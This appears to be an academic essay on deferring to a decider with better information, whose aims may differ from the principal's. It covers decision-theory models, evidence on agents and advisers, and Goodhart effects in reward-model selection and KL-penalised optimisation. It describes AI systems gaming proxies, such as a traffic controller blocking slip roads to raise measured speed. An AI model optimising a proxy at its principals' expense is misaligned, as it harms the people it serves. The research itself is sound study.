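Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers problems with two states, two acts and a private signal that can take two values. Each party has a cutoff, the probability at which it switches acts. Xu proves that the principal strictly gains by deferring if and only if one of the decider's two possible probabilities is below both cutoffs and the other is above both. The two probabilities must therefore differ by more than the gap between the cutoffs. If the ticket costs 0.5, the principal's cutoff is 0.5, and a decider with a distaste of 0.3 has a cutoff of 0.8, so they disagree whenever the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.8. The principal still gains by deferring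 if the forecast moves the decider's probability to either 0.05 or 0.95.

Xu also proves that a misaligned decider can become less useful as it learns more. Suppose both parties think rain is 80% likely and the ticket costs 0.4. A decider with a distaste of 0.3 has a cutoff of 0.7, so it buys, and the principal expects to gain 0.4. Suppose the decider then gets a forecast that moves its probability to 0.9 two times in three and to 0.6 otherwise. It refuses at 0.6, so the principal's expected gain falls to ⅔ × 0.5, or about 0.33. She would buy at either probability, since both exceed 0.4, so the forecast's only effect is that the decider sometimes refuses a ticket she would want.

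One of Xu's motivating cases is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An algorithm scores reports of maltreatment, and the highest scores automatically trigger an investigation. Social workers decide on the rest. Xu imagines a worker who knows things about a case that the algorithm can't take into account, but who investigates too little because he finds investigations burdensome. If his information can take only two values, the service benefits from his judgement only if both he and the service would want to investigate given one value and not to investigate given the other.

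When information can take more than two values, a decider may choose well after some signals and badly after others. The principal then has to add up the gains and losses.

### Separating what the decider knows from what it wants

To do this, it helps to imagine an aligned decider, which has the actual decider's beliefs but the principal's preferences. Let *P* be the payoff the principal expects if she decides alone, *A* the payoff she expects from the aligned decider, and *D* the payoff she expects from the actual one. Then

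gain from deferring = (*A* − *P*) − (*A* − *D*) − fee.

The first bracket is the value of the decider's information. The second is the loss from misalignment, the payoff she misses because the decider acts on its own preferences. If she would adopt the decider's beliefs once she learned them, neither bracket can be negative. Since *A* cancels out, she doesn't need it to decide whether to defer. But *A* shows whether a bad decider has the wrong aims or the wrong beliefs, which call for different remedies.

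For the walker and her cautious housemate, *P* is 5, *A* is 6 and *D* is 5. The barometer is worth 1 to her and his caution takes away 1, so she would lose by paying him anything.

Herrmann and colleagues give two examples in which someone decides whether to open a box. In the simpler one, the box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and leaving it closed yields 0. Deciding alone, the principal would open it, since the expected payoff is (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2. Before choosing, the decider looks into another box and learns one value that the first box doesn't contain.

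Herrmann and colleagues describe the decider's utility as the principal's plus a constant, which is equally likely to be +4 or −3. Adding a constant to the utility of both acts would not change any choice, as with the walker's utilities. But in their calculations they add it only to the utility of opening, as if the decider liked or disliked opening boxes. The table shows the utility each party expects from opening once the decider has ruled out a value.

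| Value ruled out | Values left | Principal's payoff | Decider's utility with +4 | Decider's utility with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 or 8 | 5.5 | 9.5 (opens) | 2.5 (opens) |
| 3 | −5 or 8 | 1.5 | 5.5 (opens) | −1.5 (declines) |
| 8 | −5 or 3 | −1 | 3 (opens) | −4 (declines) |

Each row has a probability of one third. An aligned decider would open the box in the first two rows, for an expected payoff of (5.5 + 1.5 + 0)/3 = 2.33. With the constant at +4, the actual decider always opens it, and the principal gets 2, the same as if she decided alone. With the constant at −3, it opens the box only when it has ruled out −5, and she gets 5.5/3 = 1.83. These two payoffs average 1.92.

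The decider's information is therefore worth 0.33 to the principal, but its misalignment loses her 0.42. Deferring would leave her about 0.08 worse off, so she should decide for herself, as Herrmann and colleagues conclude. But the margin is small. No constant between −1.5 and +1 would have changed any choice. And if she thought there was one chance in five that the decider had no bias, with the remaining probability split evenly between +4 and −3, deferring would break even.

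The other box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, again with equal probability. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so the principal alone would leave it closed and get $0. The decider again rules out one value. The decider's utility is the square root of the amount, with a minus sign for losses, so the four values have utilities of −20, 5, 10 and 15.

| Value ruled out | Principal's payoff from opening | Decider's utility from opening | Decider's choice |
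|---|---|---|---|
| −$400 | $116.67 | 10 | opens |
| $25 | −$25 | 1.67 | opens |
| $100 | −$50 | 0 | declines (a tie) |
| $225 | −$91.67 | −1.67 | declines |

An aligned decider would open the box only after ruling out the $400 loss. This happens one time in four, so an aligned decider would be worth $116.67/4 = $29.17 to the principal. The actual decider also opens the box after ruling out the $25 outcome, so it is worth ($116.67 − $25)/4 = $22.92. Misalignment therefore costs the principal $6.25 of the $29.17 that the information is worth. This cost would rise to $18.75 if the decider broke its tie by opening the box.

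In this example, the decider charges a fee of $50, and Herrmann and colleagues still recommend deferring. This is a mistake by the principal's own preferences. Deferring is worth $22.92 to her before the fee, so she would lose $27.08 on average. She shouldn't pay $50 even to a perfectly aligned decider with the same information.

They are also wrong to describe the decider as risk-averse and to credit its caution with protecting the principal from the loss of $400. Her protection comes from the decider's information, and its preferences reduce that protection. The decider weighs amounts by their square roots, which shrinks large amounts the most. To the principal, losing $400 is sixteen times as bad as gaining $25 is good, but to the decider it is only four times as bad. So the decider opens the box after ruling out $25, when she would want it to decline.

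### Scoring a decider on many problems

Herrmann and colleagues reach their recommendation with a scoring method adapted from the philosopher Jason Konek. It applies when the principal doesn't know which decisions will come up but can say how likely each one is. Every decision is whether to accept a gamble, and refusing always yields 0. A chooser errs by accepting a gamble that loses or refusing one that would have won. The "loss" is the average amount lost or forgone through these errors, weighted by the principal's probabilities for the states and for the gambles on offer.

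This is a sensible measure when everyone faces the same gambles. Someone with perfect foresight would accept every winner and refuse every loser, and each error lowers the payoff from that ideal by exactly the amount at stake. So

loss = expected payoff with perfect foresight − expected payoff of the actual chooser.

The first term is the same for everyone, so the chooser with the smallest loss has the highest expected payoff. In the box with −5, 3 and 8, perfect foresight is worth 11/3, or 3.67. An aligned decider's loss would be 1.33, the principal's is 1.67 and the actual decider's is 1.75, which is the same ranking as before.

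Losses aren't comparable when the parties face different gambles, because someone offered better gambles can miss out on more. Herrmann and colleagues therefore define a "gain", the average amount won on gambles that the chooser rightly accepts. They subtract the gain from the loss and recommend the chooser with the lower net score.

The net score counts missed gains twice. Refusing a gamble that would have won 8 adds 8 to the loss and leaves 8 out of the gain, making the score 16 worse than accepting would. Accepting a gamble that loses 5 makes the score only 5 worse than refusing would. The score therefore favours choosers who accept too much. In the box with the possible loss of $400, never opening the box misses every win and scores 87.5. Always opening it has a loss of 100 and a gain of 87.5, so it gets a better, lower score of 12.5, even though it loses $12.50 on average and leaving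 the box closed loses nothing.

In their examples, Herrmann and colleagues depart from this definition and also count avoided losses as gains. Every error then counts double, and the score equals the average payoff of always accepting minus twice the chooser's expected payoff. This score ranks choosers correctly if they all face the same gambles. For the $400 box, the principal's score is −12.5 and the decider's is −58.33, a difference of twice the $22.92 that the decider is worth before its fee. But −58.33 excludes the $50 fee. Because every dollar counts twice, including the fee raises the decider's score to 41.67, which is worse than the principal's.

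A table in the extended version of the paper does include the fee, but only when the decider opens the box. Even then, the principal's outcomes average −$2.08, and she would do better to keep the decision. The score for the other box also contains an error. The decider's eight gains add up to 43, but the published sum includes only six of them and comes to 32. With the correct sum, the decider scores −1.83 instead of −0.92, and the principal's −2 is still better.

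Comparing expected payoffs directly avoids these problems. It gives the right answer whether or not the parties face the same gambles, and any fee can be subtracted at the end.

### Estate agents and their own homes

In real cases, we can't look up a decider's utility function, but some deciders make the same kind of decision for themselves as for other people. When an estate agent sells her own home, she has the same knowledge she uses for clients, but she is the owner, so there is no misalignment. If she does better for herself than for her clients, the difference is an estimate of how much clients lose because of misalignment.

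The way agents are paid gives good reason to expect a difference. In the United States, the commission on a home is typically 5–6% of the price, and the buyer's and seller's agents usually share it. After her firm takes its part, the seller's agent may keep about 1.5% of the price. If she persuades a client to hold out for another $10,000, she earns about $150 more for what may be weeks of extra work.

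Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared nearly 100,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 in which an agent owned the home. After adjusting for house characteristics, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. On a $200,000 house, the difference is $7,400, so a client would have to value each day saved at almost $780 for the quicker sale to be worth it.

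This comparison works only if agents' homes don't differ from their clients' homes in ways that the data leave out. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, argue that they do differ. They used the text of property listings to capture features missing from the standard data. In an earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018) found that agents' own homes sold for 3–4% more in both Phoenix and Atlanta before they controlled for the text, but that this premium faded once they did. Much of the apparent effect of misalignment may therefore have been a difference between houses. But controlling for the text could also hide some of the real effect, if agents write more persuasive listings for their own homes.

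*Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions* estimates an intermediate premium of about 1.6%, or $3,200, for sellers identified in its data as real estate licence holders. Their relatives get about the same. Both groups seem to use what they know to time the market, so part of the premium may come from choosing when to sell. Even a hard-working agent may not be able to give a client this choice of timing, because the client has often already decided to move.

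To decide whether to hire an agent, a seller needs to know both the cost of the agent's misalignment and what she would get on her own. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magne (2009), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, compared home sales by agents in Madison, Wisconsin, with sales through a website where owners sell their homes themselves. Before commission, the owners' prices were no lower than the agents', but their homes took longer to sell and were less likely to sell at all. Some of this may reflect who uses the website, since Hendel and colleagues also found that patient sellers tend to choose it.

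On price alone, these sellers had little to gain from an agent, and the commission exceeded even the highest estimate of the cost of misalignment. An agent mainly offers speed and a better chance of a sale. An owner who has to move by a certain date may reasonably pay for that, and has more reason to than one who can wait.

### Financial advisers who take their own advice

The same kind of comparison gives a very different result for financial advisers, who don't buy better portfolios for themselves than they recommend to clients. Conflicts of interest therefore can't be the whole explanation for clients' expensive portfolios, although critics often blame the commissions that many advisers earn on the funds they recommend.

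Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested this with records from two Canadian firms. The 2018 version of their paper covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. Clients had to approve each trade, so they didn't defer completely, but their advisers had a lot of influence. When an adviser died, retired or left the industry, most of their clients moved together to a new one. Only about 1% of a client's fund purchases coincided with purchases by the future adviser before the move, and that share more than quadrupled afterward.

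The advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. Clients' funds charged an average of 2.36% a year, and advisers' own funds 2.43%. Clients put 1.5% of their money into passive funds, which track a market index at low cost, and advisers 1.2%. Both groups tended to buy funds that had recently done well. After all fees and commissions, and adjusting for risk, clients earned 3.2% a year less than passive benchmarks and advisers earned 3.0% less.

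The evidence suggests that advisers don't hold expensive funds just to win clients' trust. Linnainmaa and colleagues followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising. With no clients left to persuade, they kept buying actively managed funds that were about as expensive as before, compared with others of the same type. Advisers with more of their own money at stake, relative to their clients', also invested more like their clients. Advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, so they weren't keeping the best investments for themselves.

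These advisers' misalignment seems to cost their clients almost nothing. But their information may have negative value, because they sincerely believe in strategies that tend to do badly. How much a client loses by following them depends on what she would do otherwise. Someone who would have bought an index fund gives up roughly 3% a year. But people who invest without an adviser also often trade too much and chase past returns, so a client who would have invested on her own might have done no better.

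The distinction matters for policy. Australia and the United Kingdom have banned commissions on financial advice, and in 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers estimated that ending conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller benefit where advisers already invest their clients' money the way they invest their own. They allow that other advisers may be less sincere, and that a firm could profit from a conflict of interest by hiring people who honestly believe in expensive funds. Such hiring is unlikely to explain their own sample, because the advisers worked as franchisees and the firms did little to select them.

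Choosing a better adviser could matter more than changing how advisers are paid. Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by the performance of their personal portfolios and found that clients of the top tenth earned 1.6 percentage points more a year than clients of the bottom tenth. But clients seem to be poor at telling good advisers from bad ones, since the advisers with the most clients were in the middle of the ranking.

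## Does deference survive when the decider has more options and searches them harder?

A more capable decider can often do things the principal can't. A fund manager can buy assets that are closed to small savers, and an AI system can compare more designs in an hour than an engineer could in a year. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of acts and situations open to a decider its reach. Greater reach can bring better opportunities but also trouble, such as high-stakes automated negotiations that the principal would never have entered herself.

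When the principal and the decider would face different decision problems, the principal should compare the payoff she expects from the decider on its problems with the payoff she expects from herself on hers. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with five boxes. The principal and the decider have the same beliefs and preferences. Leaving a box closed yields 0, and both open a box unless its average payoff is negative.

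| Box | Possible contents, equally likely | Average | Choice | Who can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3 or 9 | 2 | open | both |
| 2 | −8, −4 or 12 | 0 | open (a tie) | both |
| 3 | −10, 2 or 3 | −1.67 | decline | both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.5 | open | decider only |
| 5 | always 5 | 5 | open | decider only |

Each party meets one of its boxes at random. The principal alone expects (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67, and the decider's choices are worth (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.90 to her. She should defer, and should pay up to 1.23 for the privilege. (The net score, which treats missed gains wrongly, puts the advantage at 1.46, so it would approve some fees that leave her worse off.)

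The decider's only advantage over the principal in this example is that it meets better boxes. It knows no more and chooses no better. A decider can also meet worse boxes. If boxes 4 and 5 each brought a loss of 3 and the decider couldn't refuse them, deferring would be worth −0.8, even though the principal would agree with everything the decider did.

### Hostile deciders with good options

Now suppose that each party must choose a box to open. The principal would open box 1, which gives her 2 on average. The decider can open only box 4 or box 5, and it wants her payoff to be as low as possible. It opens box 4, which gives her 2.5 on average, so she still does better by deferring. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, deferring is better whenever even the worst of the decider's options is better for her than the best of her own.

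One more option can reverse the result. If the decider could also open box 3, it would, and she would lose 1.67 on average. Even letting it leave every box closed would reverse it, since she would then get 0 instead of 2.

A decider with the principal's beliefs and preferences would ignore the bad additions, so extra options could never make it less useful to her. Most misaligned deciders are somewhere between this ally and the enemy. An added option matters only if such a decider picks it, and it hurts the principal only if it is worse for her than what the decider would otherwise have picked. Whether more options help her therefore depends on what kind of option the decider ranks highest when it has many to choose from.

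### Picking the highest score

Suppose the decider scores every option and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the option's true value to the principal plus an error. The error may come from a mistake about the option or from a difference between what the decider and the principal want, and both affect the choice in the same way. An error that is the same for every option does no harm, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes.

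Suppose the true values and the errors are all independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since values and errors are equally spread out, an option's expected true value is half its score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of *N* scores averages √2 × *M*, where *M* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from that distribution. The expected true value of the pick is half of this, or *M*/√2.

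Going from 100 options to 10,000 raises *M* from about 2.5 to about 3.9 and the value of the pick from 1.8 to 2.7. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 log *N*) as an upper bound that *M* gets ever closer to as *N* grows, so the pick keeps improving, but slowly.

The principal will be disappointed if she takes the scores at face value, because the highest-scoring of 10,000 options scores 5.4 on average, twice what it is worth. She should still defer unless she can examine many options herself. Even with perfect judgement, she would need about 16 options to match the decider's pick from 100, and about 190 to match its pick from 10,000. If the errors were three times as spread out as the values, the pick from 10,000 options would still be worth 1.2.

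### Errors with heavy tails

This favorable result depends on how a very high score comes about. If values and errors are normally distributed, a score of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to combine a value of 3 with an error of 3 as a value of 0 with an error of 6.

Now suppose large errors are less rare, with a probability density that falls only with the fourth power of their size. For a score of 6, an average option (value 0) with an error of 6 is then more than five times as likely as an even split. For a score of 12, an average option with an error of 12 is about four million times as likely as an even split. More extreme scores are therefore less informative about an option's value.

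A simpler case shows how this affects the principal's payoff. Suppose the scores are exactly right, except that the decider wildly overrates one option in 1,000. The overratings vary enormously in size and are unrelated to value. If any options are overrated, the decider picks one of them, and its average value is 0. The table gives the expected value of the pick.

| Number of options | No error | Normal error | One option in 1,000 overrated |
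|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 100 options, the decider that makes rare, huge errors is the better choice. With 10,000, it is no better than picking at random.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as the size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about errors that are independent of value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the average value of options that score above a threshold returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors is lighter than exponential and there is no upper limit on value, that average grows without limit. (Kwa and colleagues'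 theorem about heavy tails also needs a technical condition slightly stronger than the definition above.)

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation stays useful. An investor in start-ups might be in this position. If a few companies return a thousand times the stake and forecasting errors are modest by comparison, a company with an extremely high forecast is probably an extreme success.

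### Errors that favour bad options

If errors are independent of value, picking the highest score can't be worse on average than picking at random, because a higher value can only improve an option's rank. A decider does worse than chance only if its errors tend to favour bad options, which can happen even with light tails.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scores are right on average at every level of value. The values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact except for options worth between −1 and 1, whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then nearly always belong to these mediocre options, because an error of 7 is much more common than a true value of 8. Kwa and colleagues say that the value of the highest-scoring options tends to 0, but it tends to 1, because the best of the mediocre options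 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. Their point still holds, because searching harder never gets the principal an option worth much more than 1, however good the best options are.

The outcome is worse if the errors vary most among the worst options. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that when values are bounded and errors are normally distributed, the value of the chosen option tends towards whichever value has the most variable errors as the search becomes more thorough. If that is the lowest value, a thorough enough search picks one of the worst options. In simulations of this kind, the chosen option was worth much less than a random choice, and in one failing setup the scores still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a similar example, in which errors tend to be larger when the true value is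 smaller, so the highest scores go to options worth almost nothing.

For example, suppose a language model writes many answers to a problem, and a reward model, a program trained to score answers, picks the highest-scoring one. Right answers score 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. A right answer outscores a wrong one 91% of the time, so a few extra answers help. But as the number of answers grows, the best wrong answer's score rises twice as fast as the best right answer's and eventually overtakes it.

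Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate the number of answers at which this happens as

exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Here the estimate is e^4.5, or about 90. The formula is rough because it overstates the best score in a small group. If half the answers are right, the expected best scores of the two groups actually meet at around 900 answers.

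Yano and colleagues also used six open reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. The conditions for eventual failure are therefore common, although failure may come only after a very large number of answers.

Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of them, the answers in the top eighth by score were at least as good as the average answer. The other six were all on a programming task. One reward model did best when choosing between two answers, and lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy when choosing among 32. For three others, any selection was worse than taking an answer at random, and accuracy fell by between 8 and 17 points. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they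 found no clear decline with up to 256 answers as long as the reward model saw both the question and the answer.

These are mostly older open models, and the results can't settle what happens in larger searches. If the top 0.01% of scores are wrong, picking the highest-scoring of 100 options has a 1% chance of selecting a wrongly scored option, compared with 63% for 10,000 options.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two small reward models and found no good evidence of heavy tails. But earlier experiments had found that optimizing such scores too hard makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on value, since answers with very large errors may have features that people dislike.

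### Objectives that leave something out

If the decider's objective omits something the principal cares about, we should expect an error that favours bad options. In the earlier cleaning robot example, a proxy that omitted the kitchen only left it dirty. The harm is greater when the omitted thing uses resources that the decider wants for something else.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

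Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. When the system has fully achieved its objective, revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are at 0, and the total is 14.1, so the designers would have done better to leave the system off.

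The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the principal always wants more of every attribute, that limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and that the decider pursues the same incomplete objective to the end. It also assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or has a bad result. Under these assumptions, the principal's utility ends up below any given level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective omits and however the decider pursues it.

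The damage in the example stops at 14.1 because reducing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more attention. The theorem has a much more drastic conclusion because it allows an omitted attribute to keep getting worse. It also excludes omitted attributes that don't compete for resources, which a decider could safely ignore.

A limited amount of optimisation can still help the principal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small changes benefit her if the decider wastes nothing and its objective covers the attributes on which extra resources would currently do her the most good. Revenue and engagement meet this condition at the start of the example, so the total rises at first. Once all four attributes are equal, optimising the same objective further no longer helps her. To continue safely, she would have to change the objective or make the decider hold the omitted attributes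 constant.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

AI developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising a system for behaving differently from a base policy, such as the language model before its last stage of training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes each thing it does. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't work reliably if errors are heavy-tailed. However high the target score and however small the penalty, some policy reaches that score on average with a smaller penalty.

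For example, suppose the base policy scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so it scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ tries. Now suppose a new policy scores that high once in 100,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score would be more than 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the base policy would be only about 0.0003. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50. If true values are light-tailed, a divergence as small as 0.0003 can hardly change their average, so the principal gains almost nothing from the higher score.

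Kwa and colleagues prove only that such policies exist, and training may well not find them. They also prove that if errors and value are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper bound, then relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without limit.

A stricter penalty can close the loophole. The chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio of the two policies' probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm, and for the policy above it is about 100 million. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that penalties from a closely related family limit how much a policy can inflate its score. Their proof covers heavy tails somewhat lighter than those in this example. But capping the score doesn't by itself guarantee any true value.

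Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do give a guarantee about true value. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation *r* across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between how often the new policy and the base policy produce each situation and action.

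The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The new policy can raise the remainder only up to a limit that depends on how far it departs from the base policy. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

The guarantee is conservative because it covers errors of every shape. In the earlier example with normal values and errors, the correlation between score and value is 0.71. If the base policy picks an option at random, the theorem guarantees a gain from picking the best-scoring of up to 12 options. The guaranteed gain is largest with four options, where it is 0.32 and the actual expected gain is 0.73. Beyond 12 options the theorem guarantees no gain, although the actual expected gain keeps rising. The theorem also doesn't cover a decider that does things the base policy never does, so it gives no assurance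 about the new options that make greater reach attractive.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the chi-squared penalty on five tasks. In the traffic task, the true goal was to shorten journeys and the proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the system raised the average speed by blocking the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic moving freely by preventing other cars from joining. The table shows the true reward in each task, where higher is better.

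| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Language model answers | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 |

In every task, the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and the proxy with the penalty did better. In the insulin task, comparing the situations the policies led to, as well as their actions, was important. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time acted much like the base policy, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

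These results are somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a principal who can't measure the true reward would have to guess that strength. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for what people actually want.

### When more capability helps

An extra option changes the outcome only if it outscores the decider's current favourite. Gui and colleagues use this fact to work out what more search is worth. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true value of options whose score is higher than a fraction *u* of all scores. Going from *N* options to *N* + 1 changes the principal's expected payoff by

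∫ *u*ᴺ(1 − *u*) d*Q*(*u*),

taken from 0 to 1. The weight *u*ᴺ(1 − *u*) is largest at *u* = *N*/(*N* + 1), so the value of the hundredth option depends mostly on scores around the 99th percentile. If true value rises with score up to some point and falls after it, the principal's payoff has a single peak too, and she should want the search to stop at the first expected loss.

A more capable decider may also know more, which removes its mistakes but not its different aims. In the example with normal errors, suppose mistakes and different aims each account for half of the error variance. If the decider stopped making mistakes, its pick from 10,000 options would be worth 3.1 to the principal instead of 2.7. The effect of further search would then depend entirely on how the decider's aims relate to the principal's among the options the decider likes best.

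*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions in which that relation is as bad as it could be. The decider knows exactly what each policy would lead to and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. Simple or random behaviour is fairly harmless in this model, but nearly all the outcomes that a powerful optimiser could bring about are bad. The proxy must then contain an enormous amount of information about the principal's preferences, because she can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. For example, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits if an arbitrary objective would yield a value of about 0.001, the principal needs at least 0.5, and no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable.

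This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that nothing can be learned about one outcome's value from the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting similar outcomes share a value, but the requirement falls only if a group of similar outcomes is easier to reach than any one of them. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy, optimised to some limited degree, does better than acting without any information, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

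More capability therefore helps the principal when the options it brings to the top of the decider's ranking are better for her than the ones they replace. If errors are independent, it keeps helping indefinitely when their tails are light enough and there is always a better option to find. It can also keep helping when true values have heavier tails than the errors. More capability hurts her when the highest scores increasingly go to options with large errors, when those errors are largest for bad options, or when the decider can raise its score by using up something she values that its objective omits. In these cases, she may do well to defer when the decider chooses among a hundred familiar options, but do better using her own judgement when there are a million new ones.

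## Is it better to hand over the decision, limit it, or only ask for advice?

A principal who would not trust a decider with every option can rule out some acts and let the decider choose among the rest, or she can ask what the decider knows and then choose herself. Economists compare these arrangements in a model where the act is a single number.

Suppose a mayor has to set a budget for repairing a bridge. The right amount in millions of dollars, called the state, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An engineer has inspected the bridge and knows the state. The mayor wants the budget to equal the state, but the engineer wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, his bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one they want. The mayor knows *b* but not the state.

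### Four arrangements and their losses

If the mayor decides alone, her best budget is 0.5. Her expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12, or about 0.083.

If she defers completely, the engineer always sets the budget too high by *b*, so she loses *b*². This loss comes entirely from misalignment, since she would lose nothing if the engineer shared her preferences. Without the engineer's information, she would lose 1/12 on average by deciding alone, so deferring is better as long as *b* is below 0.289, the standard deviation of the state.

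She could also let him choose any budget up to 1 − *b*. If the state is below 1 − 2*b*, he sets the budget he wants and she loses *b*². If it is higher, he picks the cap. The gap between the cap and the state then ranges evenly from *b* to −*b*, so its average square is *b*²/3. Her expected loss is

(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

Finally, she could ask him for the right figure and set the budget herself. If she believed his figure, he would add *b* to the truth. If she subtracted *b* to correct for this, he would add 2*b*, and so on. She can't trust any exact figure he gives, because he knows how she will use it.

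The engineer can still tell the mayor something. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the state is in. With a bias of 0.1, the engineer can say whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the mayor sets the budget at the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants a budget of 0.4, equally far from both. He prefers the lower budget when the state is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so he has no reason to lie. The mayor's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

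With more than two ranges, each must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. The number of ranges, *N*, can be at most the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and the mayor's loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one range is left, so the advice is worthless. Even with a smaller bias, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*), in which the adviser's words carry no information and the listener ignores them. The table's figures for advice therefore assume the most informative equilibrium.

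| Bias | Deciding alone | Full deference | Deference with a cap | Advice | Advice through a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.070 |

At a bias of 0.3, full deference is worse than deciding alone, but deference with a cap is still much better. It stays better than deciding alone until the bias reaches 0.5. The cap is then also 0.5, so the engineer always sets the budget she would have set without him.

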